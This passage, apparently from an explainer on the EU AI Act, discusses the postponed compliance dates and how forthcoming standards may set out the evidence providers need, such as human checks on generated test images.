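The new dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the postponement should give the EU's standardisation committee time to publish those standards, which will set out how providers can comply. The standards could specify what evidence a provider needs for each paragraph, including whether people have to check the true class of generated test images.
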